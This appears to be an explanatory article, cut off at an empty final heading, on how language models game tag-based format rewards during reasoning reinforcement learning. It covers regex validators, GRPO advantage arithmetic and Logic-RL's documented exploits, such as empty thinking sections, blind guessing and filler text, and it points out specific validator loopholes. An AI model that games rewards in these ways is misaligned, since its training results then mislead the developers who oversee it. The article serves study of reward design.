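# Gaming of tag-based format rewards in reasoning reinforcement learning

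## How training rewards use thinking and answer tags

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A format reward is the part of the score that depends only on a response's layout. Developers who want a model to reason step by step often require it to put its working inside one pair of tags and its result inside another, and they add points when the tags are in the right places. Because these points don't depend on the text between the tags, a model can learn to get them by leaving the thinking section empty or by repeating tags, and models have done so in a number of training runs.

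### Answers that a program can check

The older method of training chat models scores responses with a second neural network fitted to human preferences. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes the alternative used for reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a deterministic tool marks each response right or wrong. For a maths problem, the tool compares the model's result with a reference answer; for a programming problem, it can compile the code and run tests.

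The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The researchers scored reasoning tasks by fixed rules because they had found neural scorers prone to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining a neural scorer would also have required more computing power.

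According to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. That makes more than five million responses, too many to mark by hand.

### The R1 template

Every question reached the model inside a short fixed text, the template. It describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about a problem and then gives the user the answer, and it spells out the layout:

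`‹think› reasoning process here ‹/think› <answer> answer here </answer>`

The text between the think tags is the thinking section, and the text between the answer tags is the answer section. If a design has no answer tags, the answer section is all the text after the thinking section.

The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the format reward in one sentence, as a reward "that enforces the model to put its thinking process between" the two think tags. The sentence does not mention the answer tags, although the template requires them, and it gives no weight or checking code. Groups trying to reproduce the method had to decide these details themselves. The revised version adds that the format reward and the reward for a correct answer have the same weight.

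Designers wanted tags for two reasons. First, a program that compares strings needs a way to locate the answer, since a response to "How much is 5+4?" may contain a 5, a 4, a 9 and a few abandoned guesses. DeepSeek required the final result of a maths problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could verify it, and answer tags serve the same purpose. Second, according to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, think tags separate the reasoning from the rest of the response, which helps interpretability and later analysis.

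How much the visible reasoning reveals is open to dispute. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* says the layout can lead users to think the displayed thoughts are the model's actual processing. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in the article that nobody really understands how these models work internally, and that people have read too much human thinking into their outputs.

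DeepSeek deliberately designed the format reward to check only structure. It did not require reflection or any particular problem-solving strategy, because its researchers wanted to observe how the model's reasoning developed by itself. Checking the quality of the thinking section would have interfered with that observation, but without such a check, the model could earn the format reward regardless of what it wrote there.

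Not all models handle the layout well. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models with the R1 template before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with the R1 template. Reinforcement learning can restore the lost ability, but such a model has to learn the layout as well as the mathematics.

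### Validator and extractor

Two pieces of code process each response. The validator checks whether the response has the required format and usually returns 1 or 0. The extractor picks out the text to grade as the answer, which is then compared with the reference answer to give the answer reward, also usually 1 or 0. DeepSeek's training system had a separate component for each job, one to check the format and one to match the answer. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, also separates them, and Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* documents one function for accuracy and another for the think tags.

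The format check and answer extraction are separate, so they can give different results for the same response. In *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic*, part of the maxent-grpo research code, the format pattern requires a thinking section followed by an answer section, while the answer pattern requires only a pair of answer tags. A response with answer tags but no thinking section fails the format pattern and still yields an answer. Other extractors ignore answer tags. The one in Mintlify's *think parser*, a documentation page for the Verifiers library, returns everything after the last closing think tag, or an empty string if there is none.

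A validator can also fail a response for reasons unrelated to the model. In February 2025, the team behind Open R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, found that DeepSeek's smaller distilled models seemed unable to earn its format reward, though other models learned to do so almost immediately. lewtun explained in *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* that the prompt for these models already ends with the opening think tag. The validator checked only the text the model generated after the prompt, so the tag it required was missing. A colleague fixed this by adding the tag back before the check.

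### Additive and gated rewards

Write F for the validator's result and A for the answer check's result, each 1 or 0. An additive reward sums them with weights:

$$R = w_F F + w_A A$$

A gated reward grades the answer only if the format check has passed. In its simplest form it is the product:

$$R = F \times A$$

DeepSeek added the accuracy and format rewards with equal weights. Other designs make the format part much smaller. A reward for arithmetic puzzles in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library has default values of 0.1 for format and 1.0 for a correct answer. A function in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.environments.rewards* that checks both format and accuracy also has a default format score of 0.1. The table gives the total for each kind of response.

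| Response | Additive, weights 1 and 1 | Additive, weights 0.1 and 1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format right, answer right | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Format right, answer wrong | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Format wrong, answer right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Format wrong, answer wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Additive rewards give credit for correct tags even when the answer is wrong, and for a correct answer in broken tags if the extractor can still find it.

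According to the documentation on Mintlify, one of TRL's functions grades only the text after the last closing think tag. If that tag is missing, the score is 0, even if the unfinished reasoning contains the correct answer. A model that rarely produces the required layout at the start of training therefore scores 0 on nearly everything, including right answers, and has little to learn from. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, the overview of a textbook chapter, leaves open whether to gate rewards this way. It says that a format reward that is too strong may distract the model from correctness, so it often needs "careful weighting or conditional application".

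### From score to training signal

The total score does not act on the model directly. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The earlier standard method trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and measures each reward against the rest of the group:

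$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its advantage, which is unrelated to the A in the answer check. The formula subtracts the group's average reward from r_i and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A response with an above-average reward has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while a negative advantage makes a response less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, including the tags, gets the same advantage. A separate limit, called clipping, keeps any single update from moving the model too far.

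Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the exact figures depend on how the code computes the standard deviation. The version that divides by one less than the group size gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

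Liu and colleagues showed that the division gives extra weight in the update to questions whose rewards vary little because nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. They proposed dropping the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes the same bias, which is one reason a small format bonus can have a large effect.

### Reading the patterns

Many validators and extractors are regular expressions, short patterns that describe a set of strings. Most characters in a pattern stand for themselves. A dot stands for any character except a line break, and an asterisk lets the item before it occur any number of times, including none. So `.*` matches any run of text on one line, even an empty one. Parentheses mark the part of the match that the program returns.

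An asterisk is greedy, meaning it matches as much text as it can. On the text `<answer>3</answer> or <answer>9</answer>`, the pattern `<answer>(.*)</answer>` captures everything from the 3 to the 9, including the tags in between. A question mark after the asterisk makes it lazy, so `<answer>(.*?)</answer>` captures only the 3. The captured text can still contain a tag, because a lazy match grows one character at a time until the rest of the pattern fits, and it will continue past a closing tag if the pattern cannot succeed otherwise.

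The pattern `<answer>(.*?)</answer>` finds nothing if the 9 is on its own line, unless the programmer turns on Python's DOTALL option, which lets the dot match line breaks. Reasoning usually fills several lines, so a validator without this option would reject most honest responses.

Anchors tie a pattern to a position. The caret `^` marks the start of the text and the dollar sign `$` marks the end, so `^<answer>` finds nothing in `Sum: <answer>9</answer>`. With another option, MULTILINE, they also match at the start and end of each line. The Open R1 fix used `^‹think›.*?‹/think›$` with both options on, so it accepted any text after a line that ended in the closing tag.

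The result also depends on which function applies the pattern. In Python's regular-expression module, `search` looks for a match anywhere in the text, `match` requires one at the beginning, and `fullmatch` requires the pattern to cover the whole text (Kuchling, *re*). With the pattern `<answer>.*?</answer>`, only `search` succeeds on `Sure. <answer>9</answer>`. On `<answer>9</answer> Done.`, `search` and `match` succeed, but `fullmatch` fails.

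A negative lookahead, written `(?!...)`, rejects a match if the pattern inside it matches the text that comes next. For example, the pattern `^<answer>(?!.*<answer>)` accepts `<answer>9</answer>` but rejects `<answer>3</answer><answer>9</answer>`, because a second opening tag follows the first. TRL's validator also uses a negative lookahead to allow only one opening think tag.

These ways of reading tags are fragile. Python's *Regular Expression HOWTO* warns that quick patterns for HTML or XML, which also use tags, handle common cases but break on special ones, and it recommends using a parser instead.

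### One response from start to finish

Take the question "How much is 5+4?", with 9 as the reference answer, and suppose the model writes:

```
‹think›
Starting with 5, adding 4 gives 9.
‹/think›
<answer>
9
</answer>
```

For the validator, use a pattern from Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview*, with DOTALL on:

`^‹think›\n.*?‹/think›\n<answer>\n.*?</answer>$`

The `\n` stands for a line break. The response opens with the think tag and a line break. The first lazy stretch matches the sentence about adding 4 and stops at the closing think tag. The answer tag follows on the next line, the second lazy stretch matches the 9, and the closing answer tag ends the text, so the validator returns 1.

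The extractor in this example uses the answer pattern from maxent-grpo, `(?si)<answer>\s*(.*?)\s*</answer>`. The `s` flag turns on DOTALL, the `i` flag makes matching case-insensitive, and each `\s*` absorbs spaces and line breaks. The pattern captures only the 9, which equals the reference answer, so the answer check returns 1.

The response scores 2 under an additive reward with equal weights, 1.1 if the format part is worth 0.1, and 1 under a gated reward. If the model had written `<answer>9</answer>` on a single line, the extractor would still have found the 9, but the validator would have returned 0 because a line break was missing, and the gated score would have dropped to 0. Replacing the sentence about adding 4 with unrelated text would not change any of these scores.

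## What counts as gaming a format reward

A model games a format reward when training makes it more likely to write loopholes, which are responses that earn format or answer reward even though the designer would reject them on reading them. A few loopholes will always appear among millions of samples, and they do little harm while they stay rare.

A model can game a format reward without intending to cheat. If responses with an empty thinking section happen to score above average, the update makes them more likely.

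Gaming a format reward is one kind of reward hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes another, in which a model passes the checker without doing the intended reasoning. In the paper's logic tasks, the model is supposed to find a general rule but can instead label the examples one by one. When a model games a tag-based reward, its answer may be correct and the problem may be in the rest of the output.

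The definition includes growth during training because a loophole that the model never samples can't grow, however flawed the reward code is. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models by reinforcement learning, argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards. Its researchers added hidden rewards for certain keywords to instruction-following tasks and found that the hidden and visible rewards compete. They could often predict whether a hack would emerge from how often the model produced it before training.

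A response that omits a closing tag and scores 0 is a format failure rather than gaming, because it earns no reward for the error. A contributor to lewtun's discussion of Open R1 described a run with the small chat model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct in which the accuracy reward rose while the format reward stayed at 0. The run had no warm-up, the opening phase in which updates start small and grow. With a warm-up over the first tenth of training, the model learned to earn both rewards. Without it, the model ignored the template and earned no format reward, so it was not gaming that reward. If it had also stopped showing its working and was collecting answer reward for bare answers, that would be gaming, but the post reports only the scores, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

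### A check that good responses could not pass

Open R1 had the reverse problem with DeepSeek's distilled models. Its validator rejected acceptable responses because they lacked the opening think tag, which the chat template had already supplied. (A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into the single string a model reads.) When lewtun asked one of these models for 1+1, the model reasoned that 1 plus 1 equals 2, closed the thinking section and put a 2 in a box.

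The validator also required answer tags, which these models don't produce unless instructed to in the system prompt. When lewtun passed the finished conversation back through the template, the template removed the reasoning because it keeps only the text after the closing think tag.

The damage from such a fault depends on the reward. If the reward is additive, every response loses the same format points, the loss cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, and the model still learns from the answer reward alone. If the reward is gated, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing.

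lewtun concluded that the distilled models probably didn't need a format reward at all, and that anyone who wanted one should override the chat template. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's documentation, gives the same warning about the supplied tag and the same remedy. The template has the tag for a reason, though. Another contributor explained that without it a distilled model typically goes back to the layout of the original chat model.

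The patch that restores the missing tag also no longer requires answer tags. It accepts legitimate responses, but it would also accept a response that begins with the closing think tag and so has an empty thinking section. Nobody in the discussion reported a model doing this, so it is a loophole rather than a known case of gaming.

### Logic-RL and its seven exploits

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes what a model did when the reward rules were too loose. The model, which had seven billion parameters, was trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. In the paper's example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. So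 Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

These puzzles suit the purpose well because a program generates them, each has exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder. Xie and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people each, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M for 3,600 steps. In the system prompt, they told the model to put its reasoning inside think tags and a list of identities inside answer tags.

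Under what they call their "early imperfect rule design", they consistently saw reward hacking. They list seven behaviours as examples:

- leaving out the thinking section and answering directly
- putting the reasoning inside the answer tags
- guessing answers repeatedly without proper reasoning
- adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- giving the correct answer in a form the extractor couldn't use
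- going back to thinking after the answer, having reasoned too little before it
- repeating the question, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning

The paper does not give the early rules or say how often each behaviour occurred, so a reader can't match a behaviour to the code that rewarded it. Some of the behaviours also fit the definition of gaming better than others. Answering directly, guessing repeatedly and copying the question fit easily, since the model gets reward while skipping the work. A correct answer that the extractor can't read looks more like a format failure, unless the early code gave it some reward anyway. Reasoning in the answer section may be sound but misplaced. A model that resumes thinking after its answer does some of the work, but too late.

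The revised rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The thinking section had to contain genuine reasoning, and the conclusion had to be readable and easy to extract. Code can enforce the tag rule by counting tags and comparing their positions, which catches missing thinking sections, second rounds of thinking and repeated answer tags. It can't catch a question copied between two correct tags, because the layout is still right. The rule about genuine reasoning covers that case, but the paper doesn't explain how its code applied the rule. It describes the format check as regular-expression extraction, which can ban a known filler phrase but can't determine in general whether a paragraph contains reasoning.

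They also recommend ending the prompt with an opening think tag, because a base model then follows the layout much more easily. This practice broke Open R1's check, so anyone who follows the advice and also counts tags has to count the one in the prompt.

### What a blind guess earns

Logic-RL's format score is 1 for a correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. The answer score is 2 for a full match, −1.5 for an answer that partly mismatches the solution, and −2 for an answer that is missing or that the code can't parse. The code grades the answer only once the format has passed. If an ungraded answer counts as missing, the totals are:

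| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format, right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct format, wrong answer | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct format, no readable answer | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Incorrect format | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Now take a model that writes the tags correctly, does no reasoning and guesses. If the guess is right with probability p, and every readable wrong answer scores −1.5, its average reward is

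$$3p - 0.5(1 - p) = 3.5p - 0.5$$

This is zero at p = 1/7. A puzzle with three people has eight possible solutions, so if all are equally likely, a blind guess succeeds one time in eight and loses only 0.06 on average. A model that works out one of the three identities and guesses the other two succeeds one time in four and earns 0.375 on average. A blind guess on a two-person puzzle would earn the same, but the training set had none.

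Later users of the scheme have interpreted the scores slightly differently. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) gives −1.5 for a partly correct answer and −2 for a completely incorrect one. On a three-person puzzle, a random guess has a one-in-eight chance of getting every identity wrong, so the average loss from guessing grows to 0.125.

The formula also applies to honest attempts, so reasoning earns more reward on average than guessing only if it gets the answer right more often. The table below compares a blind guess with the starting model, using the accuracy Xie and colleagues measured before training and assuming every response passes the format check.

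| People | Chance of a correct blind guess | Average reward of guessing | Accuracy before training | Average reward at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.06 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6.3% | −0.28 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.1% | −0.39 | 11% | −0.12 |
| 6 | 1.6% | −0.45 | 6% | −0.29 |
| 7 | 0.8% | −0.47 | 2% | −0.43 |

On puzzles with three people, a real attempt earns almost a full point more than a guess, but with seven people the difference is only 0.04 because the untrained model hardly ever succeeds either way. If all the training puzzles had been that hard, the reward would have barely favoured thinking over guessing.

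A guess with a negative average reward can still become more likely, because the update compares each reward with a baseline, which can be very low early in training. Suppose three of four responses to a puzzle have broken tags and score −3 each, while the fourth is a well-formed wrong guess that scores −0.5. The group's average is −2.375, so under GRPO the wrong guess has an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more likely. If the other three responses were correct and scored 3 each, the same guess would have an advantage of about −1.73. Xie and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which they found more stable than GRPO, but the same thing happens under any method that compares rewards with an average.

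Guessing also scores better than leaving the answer out, which earns −1 even with perfect tags. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, similarly argues that when a reward checks only the final answer, guessing and then verifying always beats giving up, and the model earns the same reward whether it derived its answer or searched for it. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts and leaves a controlled training experiment to later work.

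### How far "nearly unhackable" goes

Xie and colleagues say that they monitored the model's outputs for hacking, refined the reward step by step, and ended with a "nearly unhackable" system. The model did learn to solve the puzzles. Training raised its accuracy on puzzles with seven people from 2% to 80%, where blind guessing would get less than 1%. With eight people, a size it never saw in training, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores on two mathematics competitions also rose relative to the starting model, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC.

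All of this evidence comes from one trained model. A reward can have loopholes that a particular run never finds, and a model that learns to reason early gains less from exploiting them. The results show that the revised reward was good enough for this model on these puzzles, but not that it is "nearly unhackable". The paper could have supported that stronger claim by counting each exploit under the old and new rules, training with one rule removed, or running the reward code on deliberately bad responses, but it reports none of these tests.

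*How RL Fine‑Tuning Turned Qwen‑7B into a Logic‑Reasoning Powerhouse* (Baobao Algorithm Notes), a republished summary of the project's early write-up, reports that heavy penalties pushed format errors below 0.1% within ten training steps on three-person puzzles. That figure counts only responses the validator rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the validator accepted bad ones.

There is also some second-hand evidence against the claim. Architect, in *Experiments with Reinforcement Learning Fine‑Tuning of a 0.5B Qwen Model*, summarises a hobbyist's attempt to use Logic-RL's original reward rules on a 0.5B-parameter model. The model collected reward for format alone, and its responses shrank to a few dozen tokens. The hobbyist then gave a high score only when format and answer were both correct, and the minimum otherwise. The model still learned to write a brief thinking section followed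 by the answer.

The model reached about 33% on five-person puzzles and 22% on six-person ones, so it wasn't guessing blindly. The hobbyist put this down to memorised answer patterns. A second summary of the same experiment, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Why My 0.5B LLM’s Reasoning Collapsed During RLHF on Logic Puzzles*, also reports the collapse but credits strict rewards with preserving the thinking section. Architect says the reasoning survived only after the hobbyist dropped a requirement from the reward. This evidence is thin, but it fits the arithmetic above. If longer reasoning doesn't make a small model more accurate, Logic-RL's scores give that reasoning no advantage over a short guess.

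### Borderline cases

Suppose a model writes one line of thought and then the correct answer. One line is enough for "How much is 5+4?", so a designer has no reason to reject the response. For a seven-person puzzle, one line can't hold the deduction. The model may have guessed, with a 1 in 128 chance of being right, or it may have found the answer without writing down the steps. You can't tell which from a single response. Accuracy far above chance over many responses rules out blind guessing, but the designer still has to decide whether unwritten work is acceptable. A designer who added think tags in order to read the reasoning would probably not accept it.

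Length by itself is a poor guide. Xie and colleagues compared two runs with different settings and puzzle difficulties. In one, responses got slightly shorter while accuracy improved, and in the other, responses kept getting longer while accuracy didn't change.

*SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that handle images as well as text, uses a reward that distinguishes honest from dishonest brevity. It multiplies three scores: one for the model's judgement of whether a question needs thinking, one for the quality of the thinking, and one for the answer. A correct guess on a complex problem gets 0 for judgement, so the product is 0. A well-formed guess still earns the format reward, because the formula adds it outside the product, although the paper says the entire reward is cancelled.

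Some reward designs encourage models to omit the thinking section. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) deals with hybrid models, which can answer with or without thinking, and with rewards that are higher for correct answers without it. A model can game these rewards by skipping the thinking section and reasoning in the answer section. Earlier methods set one length cap for all answers without a thinking section. The paper sets a separate cap for each question, based on how long the answer section is when the model does think.

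Whether trying out answers counts as gaming also depends on the designer's purpose. Checking every possible combination of knights and knaves is a sound way to solve a small puzzle, and Xie and colleagues welcome it when their model proposes to test both possibilities. On a science problem that asks for a derivation, the same approach could be what the designer wanted to prevent.

Automatic measures of gaming have to separate it from acceptable output without the designer's judgment. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) compares the thinking section with a list of phrases that reveal the answer, such as "the correct answer is", and counts close matches in meaning as hacking. This method could count a thinking section that reasons carefully and then ends with such a phrase as hacking, along with one that contains only the phrase.

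Logic-RL has an unresolved case, because its designers had not decided whether to reject responses that mixed languages. The training puzzles were all in English, yet Chinese words began to appear in the thinking section. These mixed responses earned reward, and training made them more common. The final answers stayed in English, presumably to earn the format reward, the paper suggests. Responses with words from other languages generally had lower answer scores, and the paper recommends a penalty for mixing languages. However, it also speculates that switching languages might help the model reason, and the summary of the early write-up calls the habit apparently beneficial.

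## Why a small format bonus can still drive training

Designers often set the format reward at about a tenth of the answer reward, assuming that a small bonus has a small effect. Under GRPO, this is true for questions the model sometimes gets right. But when every response to a question is wrong, their rewards differ only by the format bonus, and GRPO scales that difference up until it counts as much as a correct answer would. On such a question, the model can learn only to produce the tags, and every exploit of a format reward depends on this incentive to produce them without doing the reasoning.

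### How the weight cancels

Take eight responses to one question. All eight are wrong, but four have the required tags and earn a bonus w. The mean reward is w/2. Each reward lies exactly w/2 above or below the mean, so the standard deviation is also w/2, and the advantages are

$$\frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1$$

The size of the bonus, w, cancels out, so the four tagged responses get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1 whether w is 1, 0.1 or 0.001. Code that computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size gives ±0.94 instead, again for any w. The small constant in the denominator has little effect unless the bonus is tiny. If the constant is 0.0001, a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.998, and even a bonus of 0.0002 gives ±0.5.

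Other splits work the same way. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for a group whose rewards are all 1 or 0, and because w cancels, the formulas also apply here. If a share p of the responses has the tags, then

$$A_{\text{tags}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{no tags}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When only one of eight responses has the tags, it gets an advantage of +2.65, so training pushes the model towards the format most strongly while the format is still rare. Once seven of the eight have tags, the one without them gets −2.65.

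Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a question's whole update is the contrast between its right and wrong responses, multiplied by a number that depends only on how evenly the group splits. The multiplier is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. So a question with eight wrong answers, four of them tagged, gets the same multiplier as a question with four right answers out of eight.

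The same effect occurs with other kinds of reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, describes a reward based on how many of 40 people named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person named, that list can get the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. In one run that scaled advantages this way, training diverged after about 850 steps, although a length control prevented this in another run with a different model.

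### What one right answer changes

Now suppose two of the eight responses are right and tagged, four are wrong and tagged, and two are wrong and untagged. With a bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.449.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, tagged | 2 | 1.1 | +1.72 | +0.775 |
| Wrong, tagged | 4 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.225 |
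| Wrong, no tags | 2 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.325 |

A wrong answer in well-formed tags now has a negative advantage, so it becomes less likely. The tags themselves can still become more common, because the advantages of the six responses that use them add up to about +1.4. The two right answers add more to that sum than the four wrong ones subtract, so the model can learn the format from its correct responses.

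The dividing line is easy to find. Let the answer reward be 1, and let G be the group size. Write n_0 for the number of responses without the format and n_c for the number that earn the answer reward. A tagged wrong answer earns w, and its distance from the group average is

$$w - \bar{r} = \frac{w\,n_0 - n_c}{G}$$

A tagged wrong answer is above average only if w times n_0 is greater than n_c, where w is the format bonus, n_0 is the number of untagged responses and n_c is the number of right answers. With a bonus of 0.1 and eight responses, w times n_0 is at most 0.7, so one right answer is always enough to make tagged wrong answers less likely. With sixteen responses, the number DeepSeek sampled for each question, w times n_0 can reach 1.5, so one right answer may not be enough while the format is still rare. If the two rewards have equal weights, tagged wrong answers become more likely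 whenever there are more untagged responses than right answers.

So a bonus below the answer reward is safe only if it is small enough for the group size and the group contains a right answer. If no answer in the group is right (n_c = 0), any positive bonus makes tagged wrong answers more likely, as long as some responses lack the tags.

How often that happens depends on how hard the questions are. At the Logic-RL model's starting accuracy, eight independent attempts would all fail less than 2% of the time on three-person puzzles and 85% of the time on seven-person ones. Bay and Yearick estimated from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. An answer reward alone gives no signal in those groups, but adding a format bonus does. That signal is harmless when all the answers are right but risky when they are all wrong.

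*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition maths with eight attempts per question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and on about 70% of the steps every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. A format bonus would have given the model a reward on those steps, but only for layout. The book also describes runs in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at 0. Verma says this is the incentive working rather than a bug, and recommends gating the reward.

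The format signal fades once the model has learned the layout, because responses with identical rewards have zero advantage. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, the poster saw the format reward rise quickly and then level off at about 0.96, while accuracy began to improve. The poster's theory is that the format signal disappears when every response complies, and that a separate penalty for drifting from the original model then weakens the habit until mistakes reappear. This fits the numbers, since with four responses per question and 96% compliance, about 85% of groups would comply completely and give no format signal. The poster didn't test the theory.

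### What happens without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed dropping the division by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of only ±0.05 in the all-wrong group. A group of eight tagged responses with four right answers gives ±0.5, ten times as much, so the bonus's small weight has its intended effect. The signs stay the same, so training still makes tagged wrong answers more likely in all-wrong groups, but more slowly.

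*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths with right-or-wrong rewards.

A weak format signal can also fail to teach the format. In *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. With ordinary GRPO, the share of correctly formatted responses rose from about 5% to 76%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, it fell to 0%, while average accuracy was almost the same (29% against 30%). The researchers attributed this to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since dropping the division removes the boost to groups in which only the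 format differs.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, takes their weighted sum, and then normalises across the whole batch. In a group where every answer is wrong and four responses have the tags, a format weight of 0.1 gives format advantages of ±0.1 before batch normalisation. The weight therefore still limits the format signal if other questions in the batch give an answer signal. If none do, batch normalisation scales the format signal up again.

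Even then, changing the weights has a limited effect. In another experiment, the GDPO researchers rewarded correct maths answers and, separately, responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and models earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps while their correctness dropped. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and the change was clear only at 0.25. Format rewards differ from length rewards, but both are much easier to earn than a reward for solving a hard maths problem.

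### A Countdown run stuck at 0.1

A student project on Countdown puzzles used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as adding 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. A correct expression earned 1, a readable but wrong one earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The method compared each of eight responses with the average of the other seven. Bay and Yearick show that this is the same as subtracting the group average, apart from a constant factor. In the all-wrong group with four readable answers, the advantages would be about ±0.06.

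Training with the same reward improved accuracy on easy puzzles but not on hard ones. With three or four numbers, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 33% to 58%. With five numbers, it fell from 0.41% to 0.16%, and the average reward on test puzzles stayed close to 0.1 throughout training, the score for a well-formed wrong answer.

At a success rate of 0.41%, about 97% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. A smaller bonus wouldn't have changed that, and it might not have weakened the format signal by much. The project used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so the steps don't shrink in proportion when nearly all the gradients are small.

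The run doesn't prove that the bonus caused the failure. The model had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, and its score was near 0.1 from the start, so it could probably already write readable answers. A model that had the format and learned nothing else would also stay at 0.1. But this model's chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 4.3% to 1.8%, which suggests that training narrowed its search. The author ran each setting only once.

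The project's alternative gave wrong expressions extra credit for resembling a valid solution. In an early version, the model collected this credit by writing `<answer>1+1</answer>`, so the author restricted the credit to expressions that used the given numbers. With that fix, single-attempt accuracy on the five-number puzzles reached 0.98%, which was still very low but better than before training.

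### When the useful action is risky

A model can also lose reward by trying to do the task properly, if the attempt makes a format error more likely. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at over several turns. The model wrote its reasoning in think tags and its next step in action tags. At first they included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, and the model soon stopped requesting frames.

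They explain that answering at once, even with a random guess, earned the format reward at little risk. Each request for frames was a chance to make a format error and score nothing. Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time, while looking at frames raises accuracy to 60% but breaks the format 30% of the time. The average rewards are:

| Format reward | Guess at once | Look at frames |
|---|---|---|
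| 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

With these invented figures, a format reward of 1 favours guessing and a format reward of 0.1 favours looking. The smaller bonus helps here because some responses are right, so the answer reward can outweigh it. It might help less early in training, when few answers are right.

He and colleagues removed the format reward. A malformed action already ended the attempt and lost the accuracy reward, so training still encouraged the correct format. In their comparison, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training when the format reward was present. They then tried rewarding every action regardless of the result, and the model sometimes repeated one action in a loop. Rewarding actions only when the final answer was right stopped the collapse in actions, though some rewarded actions didn't match the reasoning before them.

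### Format alone on school maths

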